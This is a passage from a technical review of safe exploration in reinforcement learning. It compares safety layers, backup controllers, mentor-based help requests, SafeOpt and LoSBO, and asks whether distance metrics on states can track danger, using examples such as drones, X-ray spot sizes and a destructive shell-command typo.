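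Dalal and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each of four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay inside a region. With the safety layer, the agent never broke a constraint in any of ten runs per task. It also learned faster, because no episode ended early at a wall.

This result depends on several conditions. An action's effects must show up within a step or so, since the layer predicts only one step ahead. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues point out that one step is not enough for their cart and drone. The limit must also leave room for momentum, so Dalal and colleagues started correcting before the object reached the wall. Their formula also assumes that at most one constraint matters at a time.

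The random episodes used for training also ran into the walls, which did no harm in simulation. Dalal and colleagues expect that in a real data centre, a cautious controller would take over whenever the temperature got too high. That controller is a teacher. The safety layer reduces the need for its help but doesn't replace it during data collection.

### Known physics and backup controllers

If engineers know the equations of motion, they can use *reachability analysis* to calculate which states are safe. A car at speed *v* that can brake at a rate *b* needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop. At 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres. Any state in which the nearest wall is farther away than the car's stopping distance is safe, provided the car brakes in time.

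Such a calculation lets an agent experiment under the protection of a *backup controller*:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The program calculates every state the action could lead to, allowing for errors in the model.
3. The program checks that the backup controller could keep the machine safe from each of those states.
4. If the check succeeds, the machine carries out the action. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

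If the machine starts in a state where the backup works, and the allowance for errors is large enough, it always has a way to stay safe. But if the floor is wet and the brakes are only half as strong as the model allows for, the car needs 20 metres to stop, and some actions that pass the check will end in a collision. Allowing for wet floors everywhere would prevent this but put much of the room off limits. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* notes that many of these methods also don't guarantee that the agent will eventually find a near-optimal policy.

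*Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Simão, 2023) gives an algorithm that needs only a small abstract model of the parts of the task that affect safety. The algorithm uses this model to move from a cautious policy to a more ambitious one without breaking the constraints. Simão considers this requirement reasonable because nobody should deploy a learning agent without understanding its safety problems.

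When nobody knows the equations, a neural network can learn an approximate version of reachability. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues use one to estimate closeness to failure. The network predicts the highest danger score on the path ahead, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would add up the scores. A score above zero means failure. If a path has scores of −0.8, 0.1 and −0.9, the maximum of 0.1 reveals a crash that the negative total would hide. This estimate helped when they combined it with recovery time, but it led to disastrous results on its own in early experiments.

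### A harmless default

The simplest backup is to stop or do nothing. It requires no training, and a designer can often tell by looking at the machine whether it will work. In Dalal and colleagues' ball task, the agent sets the ball's velocity directly, so an action of zero keeps the ball where it is. An agent that starts inside the permitted region can therefore always stay there by choosing zero.

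In the spaceship task, the agent controls thrust instead. The default that protects the ball fails here because the ship has momentum, so it keeps drifting with the engines off and may hit a wall.

A helicopter in flight is a worse case because it needs constant corrections to stay up, and cutting the power brings it down sooner. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues chose their drone and cart partly because both fail if the controller does nothing, and because failure is already unavoidable in some states. They contrast this with MASE, an algorithm whose safety guarantee relies on an emergency stop that works in every state. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* likens that assumption to being able to stop time.

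Many machines fall between these cases. Stopping is safe for a slow warehouse robot, but a fast one needs room to brake, and a car that stops in the middle of a motorway is in danger. The designer then has to work out where the default is safe, which again calls for reachability analysis.

### Resets and recovery

In most experiments, a program resets the agent after each episode. On a real machine, somebody has to do this by hand. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* mentions an earlier method with strong guarantees that needed a manual reset at every time step. The paper's own method, SOOPER, needs a reset only between episodes, and the paper leaves learning from a single uninterrupted run as an open problem.

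A *recovery policy* tries to bring the agent back without outside help. Yang and colleagues' guide can serve as one. The student controls the machine at the start of each run, and as soon as it incurs a cost, the guide takes over until the run ends. The student broke the limit early in training when it acted alone. When only the guide acted, the runs were safe, but the student never learned a policy that was both safe and good.

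This arrangement works because Yang and colleagues limit the total cost of an episode, so one contact with a hazard is acceptable. If the first contact destroys the machine, the guide takes over too late. Recovery then has to begin before any damage, as it does with the cart and drone, and somebody has to estimate the point after which recovery is impossible.

### Learning from near misses

An agent could learn about danger from near misses, without the damage of a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues suggest this as future work for their theory of asking for help. Near misses would be especially useful where a catastrophe can happen only once, since the agent can't learn from repeated ones.

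Dalal and colleagues' experiments show that a penalty for near misses may not be enough. As an alternative to the safety layer, they gave the agent a large penalty whenever it came within a set margin of a wall. They tried six margins in each of the four tasks, and a substantial share of episodes still ended in a violation with every margin. The safety layer used similar information, the distance to the wall, but changed the agent's action before it could lead to a violation.

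Language models may be able to learn more from each warning. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes EPO-Safe, a method in which a model attempts a task several times, receives a bare danger signal, and then writes down a hypothesis about the rule. In one small test world, the model inferred that certain squares were dangerous only when entered from the north, and found a safe detour. Models that reflected on reward alone dismissed the detour. The tasks were simulated and the model could try again after a warning, so the results don't show that it could learn before a first irreversible mistake.

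Near misses also have to exist. Tilting a helicopter 25 degrees when the limit is 30 gives a useful warning, but in the Heaven or Hell problem, the wrong action leads straight to Hell without warning.

### A language model as the teacher

A language model already encodes broad knowledge of many tasks, so it is an obvious candidate for a teacher. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025) uses one as the teacher in simulated cyber defence, where earlier methods needed a separately trained agent to give advice.

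The model can also write its advice as a program, which takes far fewer calls to the model than consulting it at every step. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 writes a policy from a description of the task. The researchers run the policy and describe any failure to the model so that it can try again. This works well in a simulated room with a locked door. On a real helicopter, the first test flight would be dangerous, so the method needs a simulator or some other way to check the program first.

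*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the decision to ask for advice from the decision to follow it. Advice may be unnecessary in an unfamiliar state if every plausible estimate favours the same action, but useful in a familiar state if a small change in the estimates would change the choice. This challenges PI-SRL, which requests advice only in unfamiliar states. A separate safety check can reject the language model's suggestion, so safety depends on the knowledge built into that check.

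| Substitute | What it assumes | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy trained in a simulator | The simulator reproduces the real dangers, and training covers the emergencies that will arise | The safety policy takes over in a state it has hardly practised |
| Training across many simulators | The simulators disagree where they are wrong | All of them leave out the same effect |
| Safe policy improvement from records | The old behaviour was acceptable, and the records cover the relevant states | The new policy repeats old mistakes or never tries anything new |
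| Safety layer | Actions have quick, roughly linear effects on a measurable quantity | Momentum carries the machine past the limit |
| Reachability analysis and backup controller | The equations and their error bounds are right | Conditions are worse than the model allows, or the bounds are so wide that little exploration is possible |
| Harmless default | Stopping or doing nothing is safe in every state the agent reaches | The machine has momentum or needs constant control |
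| Reset or recovery policy | The first mistake is survivable | Recovery starts after the point of no return |
| Near misses | Danger gives a warning before it does damage | The first warning is the catastrophe |
| Language model | The model knows the task, and something else can check its advice | Plausible but dangerous advice gets past the check |

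## What must be true of a distance for safety to rest on it?

Several of the substitutes for a teacher also rely on a distance to protect the agent. An agent with a mentor can use the distance to decide when to ask for help, and one that has no mentor but starts with a few safe states can use it to work outwards from them.

Both uses need a limit on how quickly danger can grow with distance. An agent that extends a safe region on its own usually has to know this limit in advance, but one that can ask for help doesn't. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can supply the limit.

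### When old advice still applies

Local generalization is the assumption that advice for one state is nearly as safe in a similar one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* states it as a formula. Let μ(*s*, *a*) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe on one step if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and let *m*(*s*) be the action the mentor would take there. Then for any two states *s* and *s*′,

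|μ(*s*, *m*(*s*)) − μ(*s*, *m*(*s*′))| ≤ *L* × ‖*s* − *s*′‖

The left side compares the mentor's action for *s* with the mentor's action for *s*′, when both are taken in *s*. The right side is the Euclidean distance between the two states, multiplied by a constant *L*. Suppose *L* is 0.01 per metre and a helicopter is 2 metres from a position where the mentor once gave advice. If the mentor's action for the helicopter's current position is safe with probability 0.999, the old advice is safe there with probability at least 0.979.

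The formula covers only actions that the mentor would take in some state. It doesn't limit how deadly other actions can be, because the mentor never advises the agent to take them. A more familiar condition is *Lipschitz continuity*, which limits how fast a function can change as its input changes. If the mentor always takes the best action, Lipschitz continuity implies local generalization.

Whether the assumption holds depends on how the designer turns a situation into numbers. In the paper's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer, so advice about one applies to the other. If the risk jumped for any spot over 3 mm, a description that recorded size as a single number might break the assumption. The paper suggests a better description that would put these two spots far apart. The assumption would then hold, but whoever builds the description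 has to know about the jump.

The agent itself only needs to know how far the current state is from the nearest of certain earlier states, not *L* or the full description.

### Asking when no similar answer is close

The paper's algorithm adds a safety check to an ordinary learning program that tries to predict the mentor's actions. On each step:

1. The learning program proposes an action for the current state.
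2. The agent searches its stored answers for states where the mentor chose that same action.
3. If one of those states is within a distance ε, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and stores the state with the answer.

The agent also asks at random on some steps, so that the learning program keeps getting new examples.

Step 2 is stricter than the rule in PI-SRL, which treats the current state as known if any stored state is within the threshold. Suppose a car has only one stored answer nearby, the mentor braked in that case, and the learning program now proposes accelerating. The stored answer is no evidence that accelerating is safe, so the agent asks the mentor.

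This check makes every mistake cheap. If the agent takes a wrong action, the mentor must have taken the same action in some state within ε. By local generalization, the mistake then costs at most *L*ε in safety. Over the whole run, the total loss is at most

*L*ε × (number of wrong proposals)

Standard learning theory limits the number of wrong proposals. A longer run gives the agent more chances to be wrong, so ε has to shrink as the planned number of steps *T* grows. The paper sets ε = *T*^(−1/(*n* + 1)), where *n* is the dimension of the state space. With this choice, the total loss of safety goes to zero.

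For the agent to match the mentor's reward as well, local generalization must also hold for the transition probabilities. That means advice from a nearby state must lead to nearly the same next states as the mentor's own choice would. An agent that moves almost as the mentor would on every step ends up in much the same states. For this result, the distance must therefore reflect where actions lead as well as their immediate danger.

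### Three limits on what a distance can do

A good distance doesn't help much if the mentor's policy could be anything. Plaut and colleagues prove that in this situation, in the worst case, an agent that rarely asks its mentor for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. This is true even if the agent knows *L* and the whole sequence of states in advance.

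The proof places the states at random on a line from 0 to 1 and divides the line into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one doesn't help predict the safe action in the next section. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and riskiest in the middle, where the risk is *L* times half the section's width. Local generalization therefore holds everywhere.

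Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, *L* is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It asks nothing in at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. A wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of surviving the run is about 1 in 77,000. The proof has to choose the number of sections carefully. With a million sections, each mistake would carry so little risk that even an agent that was always wrong would survive with a probability of at least 61 per cent.

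The agent can succeed if it knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of states for which the set contains a policy for every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than *x* metres" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes for the farther of two obstacles but not the nearer. In the proof with the line, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, so it grows without limit as the runs get longer.

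A finite VC dimension is enough if the states are somewhat random, meaning that no small region has too much of the probability. If an adversary can choose the exact states, the set must meet the stricter condition of a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which means that some learner can predict the mentor with a limited number of mistakes on any sequence of states. Under either condition, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both go to zero as the planned run gets longer.

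Without local generalization, even a simple set of policies and somewhat random states are not enough for safety. Plaut and colleagues prove this with a case where any action other than the mentor's is fatal. For example, the mentor might say "go" everywhere on a line of states except in one short stretch, where going is fatal. If the stretch covers a hundred-thousandth of the line, about ten of a million random states fall inside it. An agent that asks on one step in a hundred will almost certainly not be asking when it first enters the stretch.

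Local generalization rules out this trap. The mentor goes just outside the stretch, so the loss from going inside it is at most *L* times the tiny distance to the edge. An agent that relies on distance is therefore safe only in a world without small, deadly exceptions to the mentor's usual behaviour.

### How many questions the agent asks

The bounds on the number of questions and on total regret grow with the same power of *T*, (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). The table gives the bound on questions for a million steps, leaving out constants.

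| Dimensions of the state space | Questions | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 3 | 178,000 | 18% |
| 6 | 373,000 | 37% |
| 12, as in the helicopter task | 588,000 | 59% |

In many dimensions, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls only slowly as the run gets longer. In twelve dimensions, it is still 45 per cent over a billion steps. The earlier algorithm by Plaut and colleagues does worse, with an exponent of (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). Over a million steps, that gives 100,000 questions in one dimension and about 759,000 in twelve.

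The cause is the number of stored answers needed to cover the space. If each variable runs from 0 to 1 and answers are spaced 0.1 apart along each one, the agent needs about ten answers in one dimension and about a trillion in twelve. The algorithm keeps the number down by accepting more distant advice. With a million steps, ε is 0.001 in one dimension but 0.35 in twelve, about a third of a variable's full range. Mistakes can then do more harm. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on the total added chance of catastrophe is 3 per cent in one dimension and 59 per cent in twelve, which is too weak to guarantee much.

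*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* suggests giving the agent recorded data at the start, so that it doesn't have to ask questions across the whole space.

The paper acknowledges that the algorithm relies on "perfectly computing distances between states", and compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. If the computed distance is too large, the agent asks an unnecessary question, but if it is too small, the agent may apply advice from a state farther away than ε. If that state is really ten times as far away as ε, the possible loss on that step is ten times as large. The agent doesn't need to know *L*, but its owner can't work out how safe a run of a given length will be without it.

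### Growing a safe region

An agent without a mentor has to infer from its own measurements that something untried is safe. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, does this for tuning problems, such as choosing the settings of a drone's controller. Each setting *x* has an unknown performance *f*(*x*) and is safe if *f*(*x*) is at least a threshold *h*. Testing a setting gives a noisy measurement of its performance. The designer has to supply at least one safe setting to start from.

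SafeOpt measures similarity with a *kernel*, a function *k*(*x*, *x*′) that describes how closely the performance of two settings is related. A common choice is

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = exp(−*d*² / 2ℓ²)

where *d* is the distance between the settings and ℓ is the *length scale*, the unit in which the kernel measures distance. The kernel is 1 for identical settings, 0.61 at a distance of one length scale and 0.01 at three. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the kernel to turn the measurements so far into an estimate μ(*x*) for every setting, with an uncertainty σ(*x*) that is small near tested settings and large far from them. (This μ is an estimate of performance, not the chance of avoiding catastrophe.) SafeOpt then computes a cautious lower bound on the performance:

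lower bound at *x* = μ(*x*) − βσ(*x*)

A larger β makes the bound more cautious. An untested setting *x*′ joins the safe region if some setting *x* already in the region satisfies

(lower bound at *x*) − *L* × *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*

Here *L* limits how fast performance can change. Suppose *h* is 0, *L* is 2, and the lower bound at the starting setting is 0.6. Every setting within 0.3 of the starting setting counts as safe. If the agent tests a setting at the edge of this region and finds a lower bound of 0.4 there, the region extends another 0.2 beyond it. At each step, SafeOpt chooses from the safe settings that might be best or might enlarge the region, and tests the one whose performance is most uncertain.

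The region can never expand across a band of unsafe settings. If *y* is an unsafe setting, its performance is below *h*, so the performance at *x* must be below *h* + *L* × *d*(*x*, *y*). The rule therefore certifies only settings closer to *x* than *y* is, and the area it certifies around *x* contains no unsafe setting. A straight line from *x* to any setting in that area passes only through safe settings. If a second safe region lies beyond an unsafe band, SafeOpt never reaches it, even if the best setting is there.

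### Getting back as well as getting there

A tuning program can test any setting next, but a robot has to travel from one state to another. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, adapt SafeOpt to this problem. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, works with a finite number of states. The agent knows exactly where each action leads, but not which states are safe. It may enter a new state only if

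- the lower bound and the distance show that the state is safe,
- the agent can get there in one step from its current safe region, and
- a safe route leads back to that region.

The last requirement follows Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), which defines safety as the ability to return. They show that searching all the policies that are safe in this sense is NP-hard, which usually means infeasible for large problems, so their algorithm searches a smaller set. SafeMDP avoids much of this computation by checking safety and the route back separately.

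Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeMDP never enters an unsafe state and eventually identifies every state it can safely reach from its start, up to a chosen accuracy. The proof assumes the agent knows *L* and has a valid bound on how irregular the safety measure is. Like SafeOpt, SafeMDP cannot reach a separate safe region.

SafeMDP guided a simulated rover across a height map of Mars, an area of 120 by 70 metres with a hill and a crater. The rover moved one metre at a time. It could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm allowed only 25. The route back matters at the crater because a rover can drive down a slope that it can't climb again. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach. A version that ignored the route back soon got stuck, and random exploration led to an unsafe move.

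The experiment was not a test of the theorem, because Turchetta and colleagues used a much less cautious β. The theorem requires

β = 2*B* + 300γ log³(*t*/δ)

where *B* is the bound on irregularity, *t* is the number of measurements, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and γ measures how much the agent could learn from *t* measurements. SafeMDP multiplies the uncertainty σ by the square root of β. After ten measurements, with δ at 0.05 and γ only 1, the lower bound would be more than 200 standard deviations below the estimate. In the experiment β was fixed at 2, which puts the lower bound about 1.4 standard deviations below. Turchetta and colleagues also had to tune the kernel to get behaviour that was both safe and useful.

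### A bound that nobody can supply

The bound *B* limits the unknown function's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the set of functions that the kernel can describe. This *RKHS norm* is larger for functions that vary more sharply between settings that the kernel treats as similar.

The kernel also provides a distance of its own. For the kernel above, it is

*d*ₖ(*x*, *x*′) = √(2 − 2*k*(*x*, *x*′))

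and the values of a function at two settings can differ by at most its norm times this distance. If the performance falls from 1 to −1 over two length scales, the norm must be at least 1.5. If it falls that far over a fifth of a length scale, the norm must be at least 10. The norm therefore limits steepness, much as *L* does, but it also depends on the rest of the function's shape and on the choice of kernel.

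In newer versions of the theory, β is the norm plus a term for the noise and the data. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues argue in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that engineers have no way to find this norm. Mathematicians have many formulas for it, including one that treats it as a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation. But Fiedler and colleagues know of no realistic case in which anyone has used one to turn practical knowledge into a number. They also report that every earlier implementation they know of used a rule of thumb for β, typically a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. The safety guarantee doesn't apply when β is chosen this way.

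To see how much this matters, they created 100 random functions, each with a norm of exactly 10, and ran each method 10,000 times on each function. The last row shows LoSBO, their own alternative.

| Method | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm guessed as 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
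| SafeOpt, true norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm guessed as 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

Final performance is measured on a scale from 0 per cent at the safety threshold to 100 per cent at the best possible value. Fiedler and colleagues allowed a 1 per cent chance of failure. When the norm was guessed too low, the average unsafe rate was just within that limit, but the rate on the worst function was 13 times as high. An engineer has only one function to tune and can't know whether it is one of the bad ones.

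A very high guess for the norm is a poor solution, because SafeOpt then often can't certify anything beyond its starting point. Even with the true norm, it got stuck in almost a third of the runs. SafeOpt also ran unsafe tests again when Fiedler and colleagues made the length scale four times too long, which made the model treat settings as more alike than they were.

### Relying on steepness alone

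LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, does without the norm. It needs the limit *L* on steepness and a limit *E* on the size of the measurement error. After measuring a value *y* at *x*, it adds every setting *x*′ for which

*y* − *E* − *L* × *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*

The proof of safety has two steps. The true value at *x* is at least *y* − *E*, and the value at *x*′ can be lower than that by at most *L* times the distance. If a test gives 0.9, *E* is 0.1, *L* is 2 and *h* is 0, every setting within 0.4 of *x* is safe. This is certain, not just highly probable, as long as *E* and *L* are correct bounds.

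LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to test next. If the model is wrong, the agent may waste tests, but it won't run an unsafe one. The user can therefore adjust β freely to improve the search. Fiedler and colleagues give no guarantee that LoSBO will explore well, and they suspect that it explores poorly in some unusual cases, although they saw none in their experiments.

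The safety of LoSBO depends entirely on *L*. If the true value in the example is 4 and the engineer assumes 2, the program certifies settings up to 0.4 away when only those within 0.2 are sure to be safe. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated *L* from the test functions themselves and added 10 per cent. The zero in the table therefore shows that the method works with a correct limit, but not that an engineer could find one.

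In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue that engineers can at least reason about *L*, because it is a limit on how fast performance changes as a setting changes. They suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. They conclude that nobody can currently ensure SafeOpt's safety in practice while it relies on a bound on the norm. Estimating *L* during exploration doesn't solve the problem, because the measurements needed for the estimate would already have to be safe.

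### Estimating the norm from data

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) reply that *L* is about as hard to estimate as the norm. They keep the norm and estimate it during exploration. After each test, their program creates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and calculates their norms. It discards roughly the largest 8 per cent and takes the largest norm that remains, unless a neural network's estimate or an earlier bound is higher. The program also replaces *L* × *d* in SafeOpt's rule with the estimated norm times the kernel's own distance *d*ₖ, so the user doesn't have to supply *L* either.

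The program's estimate fell below the true norm on only 2 of 200 test functions. But Tokmak and colleagues built these functions in much the same way as the random ones, which favours the method. They also used the method to tune two settings of a controller that balances a real pendulum, and all 30 iterations were safe.

Tokmak and colleagues' safety theorem assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. They acknowledge that nobody can sample from the true function's distribution, so their choice of random functions amounts to a prior belief about the true one. Instead of guessing a number, the user has to trust a method for generating plausible functions. With the settings in their experiments, the theorem guarantees only about an 89 per cent probability of a completely safe run, and this guarantee holds with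 99 per cent confidence.

Tokmak and colleagues also estimate separate norms for small areas around the tested settings. A single norm for the whole space can be needlessly large, because performance often changes most sharply where the agent shouldn't go. In their example, a system's distance from its target is multiplied by *a* at every step. At *a* = 0.9999 the distance slowly shrinks toward zero, while at 1.0001 it grows without limit. A norm that covers both values has to allow for this sudden change, but a local norm on the safe side doesn't.

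In May 2026, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, who come from both sides of the dispute, proposed a method with a firmer mathematical basis in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*. The method starts from the smoothest function that passes through all the measurements. The norm of this function is never larger than the true norm, and it approaches the true norm as the measurements get closer together. For many common kernels, though not the one given above, theory describes how fast the gap shrinks. The program can therefore compute the norm from measurements at several spacings, fit a curve to the results, and extrapolate to a spacing of zero.

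For example, suppose the squared norm is 60 when the measurements are 0.4 apart, 80 when they are 0.2 apart and 90 when they are 0.1 apart. The gap to 100 halves each time the spacing halves, so the estimated norm is √100, or 10. A narrow dip between the measurements would make this estimate too low. No finite set of measurements can rule out such a dip without an assumption about smoothness. Wenzel and colleagues assume that the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires.

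Their method also needs noise-free measurements and safe access to the function wherever it samples. This suits an engineer who can compute the function in advance, for example when replacing a slow but reliable controller with a faster approximation. An agent that is still finding out where it can safely go can't take those measurements. Wenzel and colleagues say no general solution to the problem exists yet.

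## In which environments does no such distance exist?

Strictly speaking, every environment has a distance, because the trivial 0-or-1 rule described earlier works on any set of states, whether they describe helicopters, chess positions or legal contracts. García and Fernández restrict their method to domains where someone can define a distance, but that restriction alone excludes no domain.

Many environments lack a usable distance that tracks danger. If the agent can observe everything that matters, such a distance exists in principle. The distance between two different states can be defined as the number of actions that are safe in one and unsafe in the other, plus a small constant so that it is never zero. This definition satisfies all the axioms, and two states separated only by the constant have the same safe actions. But a designer who could compute this distance would already know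 which actions are safe and wouldn't need it. In practice, people measure something easier, such as metres or characters, and hope that it reflects danger.

### Two ways to misjudge a state

A bad distance can make an agent treat a dangerous state as familiar. The agent then relies on experience that doesn't apply, and may crash. A bad distance can also make a harmless state seem strange. An agent with a teacher then asks an unnecessary question, while an agent without one stays away and may never find the better behaviour beyond that state.

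A crash and an unnecessary question are seldom equally bad. If a crash is as bad as 10,000 unnecessary questions, it is worth asking up to that many to prevent one crash. When the distance roughly tracks danger, the designer can lower the threshold θ so that the agent asks more and crashes less. But some distances put dangerous states closer to the agent's experience than harmless ones. Any threshold low enough to make the agent ask about the dangerous states then makes it ask about the harmless ones too.

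### Mixed units

Suppose a drone has two states in memory. In state A it is 10 metres up and sinking at 2 metres per second, and in state B it is 12 metres up and sinking at 9 metres per second. The drone is now 12 metres up and sinking at 2.5 metres per second. The unit used for height determines which stored state is nearer.

| Unit for height | Distance to A | Distance to B |
|---|---|---|
| Metres | 2.06 | 6.5 |
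| Millimetres | 2,000 | 6.5 |

With height in metres, the drone copies the gentle correction from A, but with height in millimetres it copies the action for a rapid fall, even though it is sinking slowly. A drone in a rapid fall would make the opposite and more dangerous mistake of copying a gentle correction from a stored state at the same height.

Changing the threshold doesn't help. With height in millimetres, a state that differs from B only by 20 millimetres of height is 20 away from it, while a state that differs only by 6.5 metres per second is 6.5 away. Any threshold that makes the first state familiar makes the second familiar too.

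The helicopter experiments may have had a version of this problem. García and Fernández used a single threshold of 0.3 for a state that combines positions, speeds, rotation rates and a quaternion, which encodes orientation. If they didn't rescale these numbers, the threshold was only 1.5 per cent of the 20-metre limit on position but larger than the change produced by the maximum permitted tilt. Tilting a level helicopter to the crash limit of 30 degrees changes one number in its quaternion by about 0.26, so a level helicopter and one at the crash limit would count as similar if nothing else differed.

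The usual remedy is to rescale each variable to run from 0 to 1:

new value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

*Mathematical Formulation and Comparative Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2026) does this to predict which land suits maize, because its data include potassium in milliequivalents per 100 grams and rainfall in millimetres.

*The Impact of Feature Scaling In Machine Learning* (Pinheiro, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) found that rescaling can make a large difference to programs that classify each item by its nearest stored examples. It used a slightly different formula, which subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. Accuracy rose from 71 to 92 per cent at telling apart seven kinds of dried bean, and from 74 to 96 per cent for three kinds of wine. The accuracy of random forests, which split the data on one variable at a time and use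 no distance, barely changed. These tests measured accuracy, not safety, but PI-SRL also chooses its actions by nearest neighbour.

Rescaling can reduce accuracy. In a letter-recognition task, it lowered nearest-neighbour accuracy from 94.9 to 94.1 per cent. It puts all variables on a similar scale, regardless of how much each one affects danger. The minimum and maximum also come from the data, so a faulty reading can distort the scale. If a sensor once wrongly recorded a tilt of 500 degrees, a real tilt of 30 degrees becomes only 0.06 on the new scale, and the agent may treat it as familiar.

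### Abrupt boundaries

A cable holds at 99 per cent of its breaking load and snaps at 101 per cent. A robot's gripper is harmless a millimetre above a wine glass but may break it a millimetre lower. Laws and medical guidelines also create sharp boundaries, such as speed limits and the size above which doctors remove a growth.

The X-ray example in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, with spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres, shows how one such boundary can spoil a distance everywhere. Suppose the mentor advises waiting for the smaller spot and operating for the larger one, and each choice is safe for 99 per cent of patients with that spot. Suppose also that waiting is safe for only 80 per cent of patients with the larger spot. Applying the smaller spot's advice to a patient with the larger one then loses 19 percentage points of safety over a tenth of a millimetre, so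 the constant *L* in local generalization must be at least 1.9 per millimetre.

A designer who wants to lose at most one percentage point can then let the agent reuse advice only within about 0.005 millimetres. This limit applies even between 1 and 2 millimetres, where the risk may hardly change, so the agent treats nearly every patient as a new case. If the designer doesn't know about the jump, they will choose a wider limit, and the agent will tell the patient with the larger spot to wait.

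One solution is to add a second number to the description, for example 0 for spots up to 3 millimetres and 10 for larger ones. The two spots are then about 10 apart, while spots on the same side of the boundary are as close as before. This is easy if the boundary is a speed limit or a published guideline, but much harder for a cable of unknown strength, because finding the boundary may mean breaking the cable.

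García and Fernández cite their car-parking task as evidence that PI-SRL can handle a sharp boundary, since the value of a position changes suddenly at the obstacle. But Euclidean distance contains no information about the obstacle. The car was safe only while the agent varied its steering little enough to stay close to the teacher's route, which avoided the obstacle.

### Text and other symbols

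A common distance between two texts is the *edit distance*, the smallest number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. It satisfies all the axioms, but it is a poor guide to what a computer command will do. This Linux command deletes a single directory of graphics software:

`rm -rf /usr/lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg`

A single edit, an extra space, splits the path in two, so the next command deletes all of `/usr`, where Linux keeps most of its programs:

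`rm -rf /usr /lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg`

The documentation of ShellCheck, a tool that finds mistakes in scripts, lists the second command as a real bug in Bumblebee, a driver for NVIDIA graphics cards. In *nvidia/nvidia systems*, a message to a Linux mailing list, Martin (2011) quotes a user who installed Bumblebee on a test partition. The installation failed halfway and left him with no `/usr` directory.

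Commands with the same effect can also be far apart. The command `cd /usr/lib/nvidia-current/xorg && rm -rf xorg` deletes the same directory as the first command but is 17 edits away from it. An agent that treated everything within two edits as familiar would run the destructive command without asking but ask about this harmless one. Language models can compare texts by meaning instead of spelling, but that has other problems.

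Categories are difficult for a different reason. Suppose a warehouse robot handles sugar, flour and acetone, and the designer numbers them 1, 2 and 3. Flour is then as close to acetone, a flammable solvent, as it is to sugar. If the designer instead makes all three equally far apart, the robot can't apply anything it learned about sugar to flour, and it has to ask about every new product, however ordinary.

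### Too many dimensions

With enough variables, nearly all states can end up about equally far from each other. In 1999, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a general version of this result. Their theorem compares the distances from a new point to a fixed number of stored points as the number of dimensions *m* grows. Let *d* be the distance to a randomly chosen stored point, and *p* any positive constant. If

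variance of (*d*ᵖ / average of *d*ᵖ) → 0 as *m* → ∞

then for any ε > 0, however small,

probability that (farthest distance ≤ (1 + ε) × nearest distance) → 1

The condition requires the spread of the distances to become small compared with their average. For example, if *m* variables are independent and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the squared distance between two random points is a sum of *m* independent terms that average 1/6 each. Its average grows in proportion to *m*, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √*m*. The standard deviation is therefore 118 per cent of the average in one dimension, 34 per cent in twelve and 12 per cent in a hundred.

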